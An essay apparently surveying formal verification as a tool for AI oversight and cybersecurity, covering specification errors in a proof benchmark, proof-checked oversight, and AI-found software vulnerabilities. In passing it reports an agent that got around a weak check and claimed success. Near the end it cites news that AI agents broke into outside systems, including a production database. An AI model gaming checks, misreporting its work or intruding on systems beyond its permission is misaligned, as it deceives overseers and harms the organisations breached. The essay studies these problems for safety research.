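The specification problem appears in this work too. One program in the security collection mixed up the order of its data when deriving a cryptographic key, but still passed every proof. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of programming tasks with formal specifications, that found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The benchmark's creators had accepted all 80. When the specification was sound, the best agents proved up to 92.3 per cent of programs correct. For small programs, at least, writing the right specification now seems a bigger problem than proving that the code meets it.

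Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by using an existing program as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents look for a faster version of a program and prove that it behaves the same way as the original. They succeeded with single Lean functions and within larger applications. The new version inherits any mistakes in the old one, but nobody has to describe the intended behaviour from scratch. Faster code that provably matches the original is at least as useful to companies training AI as to safety researchers, so this use offers safety no clear advantage.

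### Checking the statement instead of the argument

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues against speeding up skills merely because safety researchers need them. Weak conceptual reasoning holds back both safety and capability research, so better reasoning would help both. It also argues that a model good at alignment research would be of limited use if people couldn't trust it. This second objection applies less to formal proof, because the proof assistant's kernel checks a proof no matter who wrote it.

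*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) bases a method of oversight on this property. Models produce text faster than people can read it, and a colleague of Miranda's had noticed students becoming confident in results they could not explain. With a checked proof, a person only has to judge whether the Lean statement means what it should. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line.

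People have already overseen mathematics this way. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the Riemann proof without reading all its code. Miranda saw the need for such oversight in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture in geometry with a construction Miranda could not follow well enough to judge.

The method saves the most work when a short, familiar statement has a long proof. Arguments about AI safety often have long, unfamiliar statements and short proofs. A company's case for releasing a model might depend on claims about how often its tests detect deception and how users will behave, which a proof assistant would have to take as premises. If an argument has 20 independent premises that are each 98 per cent likely, the chance that all are true is 67 per cent (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), even if the deduction is valid. Formalising the argument would still help,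 because its author would have to list the premises.

People also make mistakes when they check formal statements, as the errors in CLEVER and in audits of mistranslated theorems show. Miranda accepts that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that whoever checks the statement has to understand its definitions and assumptions. Miranda still thinks mathematics could in principle express most of what people care about, even love, but gives no worked example. Ammann plans tools that would show reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Researchers have yet to test such tools on real decisions, so the claim that formal statements can help people oversee arguments outside mathematics and software is still a forecast.

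### Defence and attack

Finding a flaw in a program is closely related to proving that it has none. Suppose a program copies messages into a space that holds 256 characters. To prove the program safe, a defender must show that no message can overflow the space, while an attacker needs only one that overflows it. A model that reasons well about what a program can do should be better at both tasks, and a failed proof attempt may point directly to the flaw.

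Anthropic's Claude Mythos model uncovered thousands of vulnerabilities in commonly used software, and the company then delayed its public release in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. The UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that people and automated tools had missed some critical ones for more than twenty years.

Defenders have used this ability too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British officials used frontier AI to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software and then fixed them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two pilot schemes helped find and fix more than 1,000. But the ITPro article also describes AI agents breaking into outside systems by themselves. OpenAI's models gained access to a production database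 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four versions of Claude breached other organisations' systems.

These reports show that general models can already find flaws in ordinary software, but none shows that the models used a proof assistant or owed their skill to training on formal proofs. Protecting that software with proofs would mean rewriting or verifying it first, so in the short term, stronger reasoning about programs could help attackers at least as much as defenders. A proof has a lasting advantage, however, because it rules out every flaw of the kind it covers, including those a stronger model might find later.

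ARIA is trying to test whether AI can make such protection practical. Through *Safeguarded AI*, it invites teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate group tries to break into each one. The agency has not yet announced who won funding in its first cybersecurity call.
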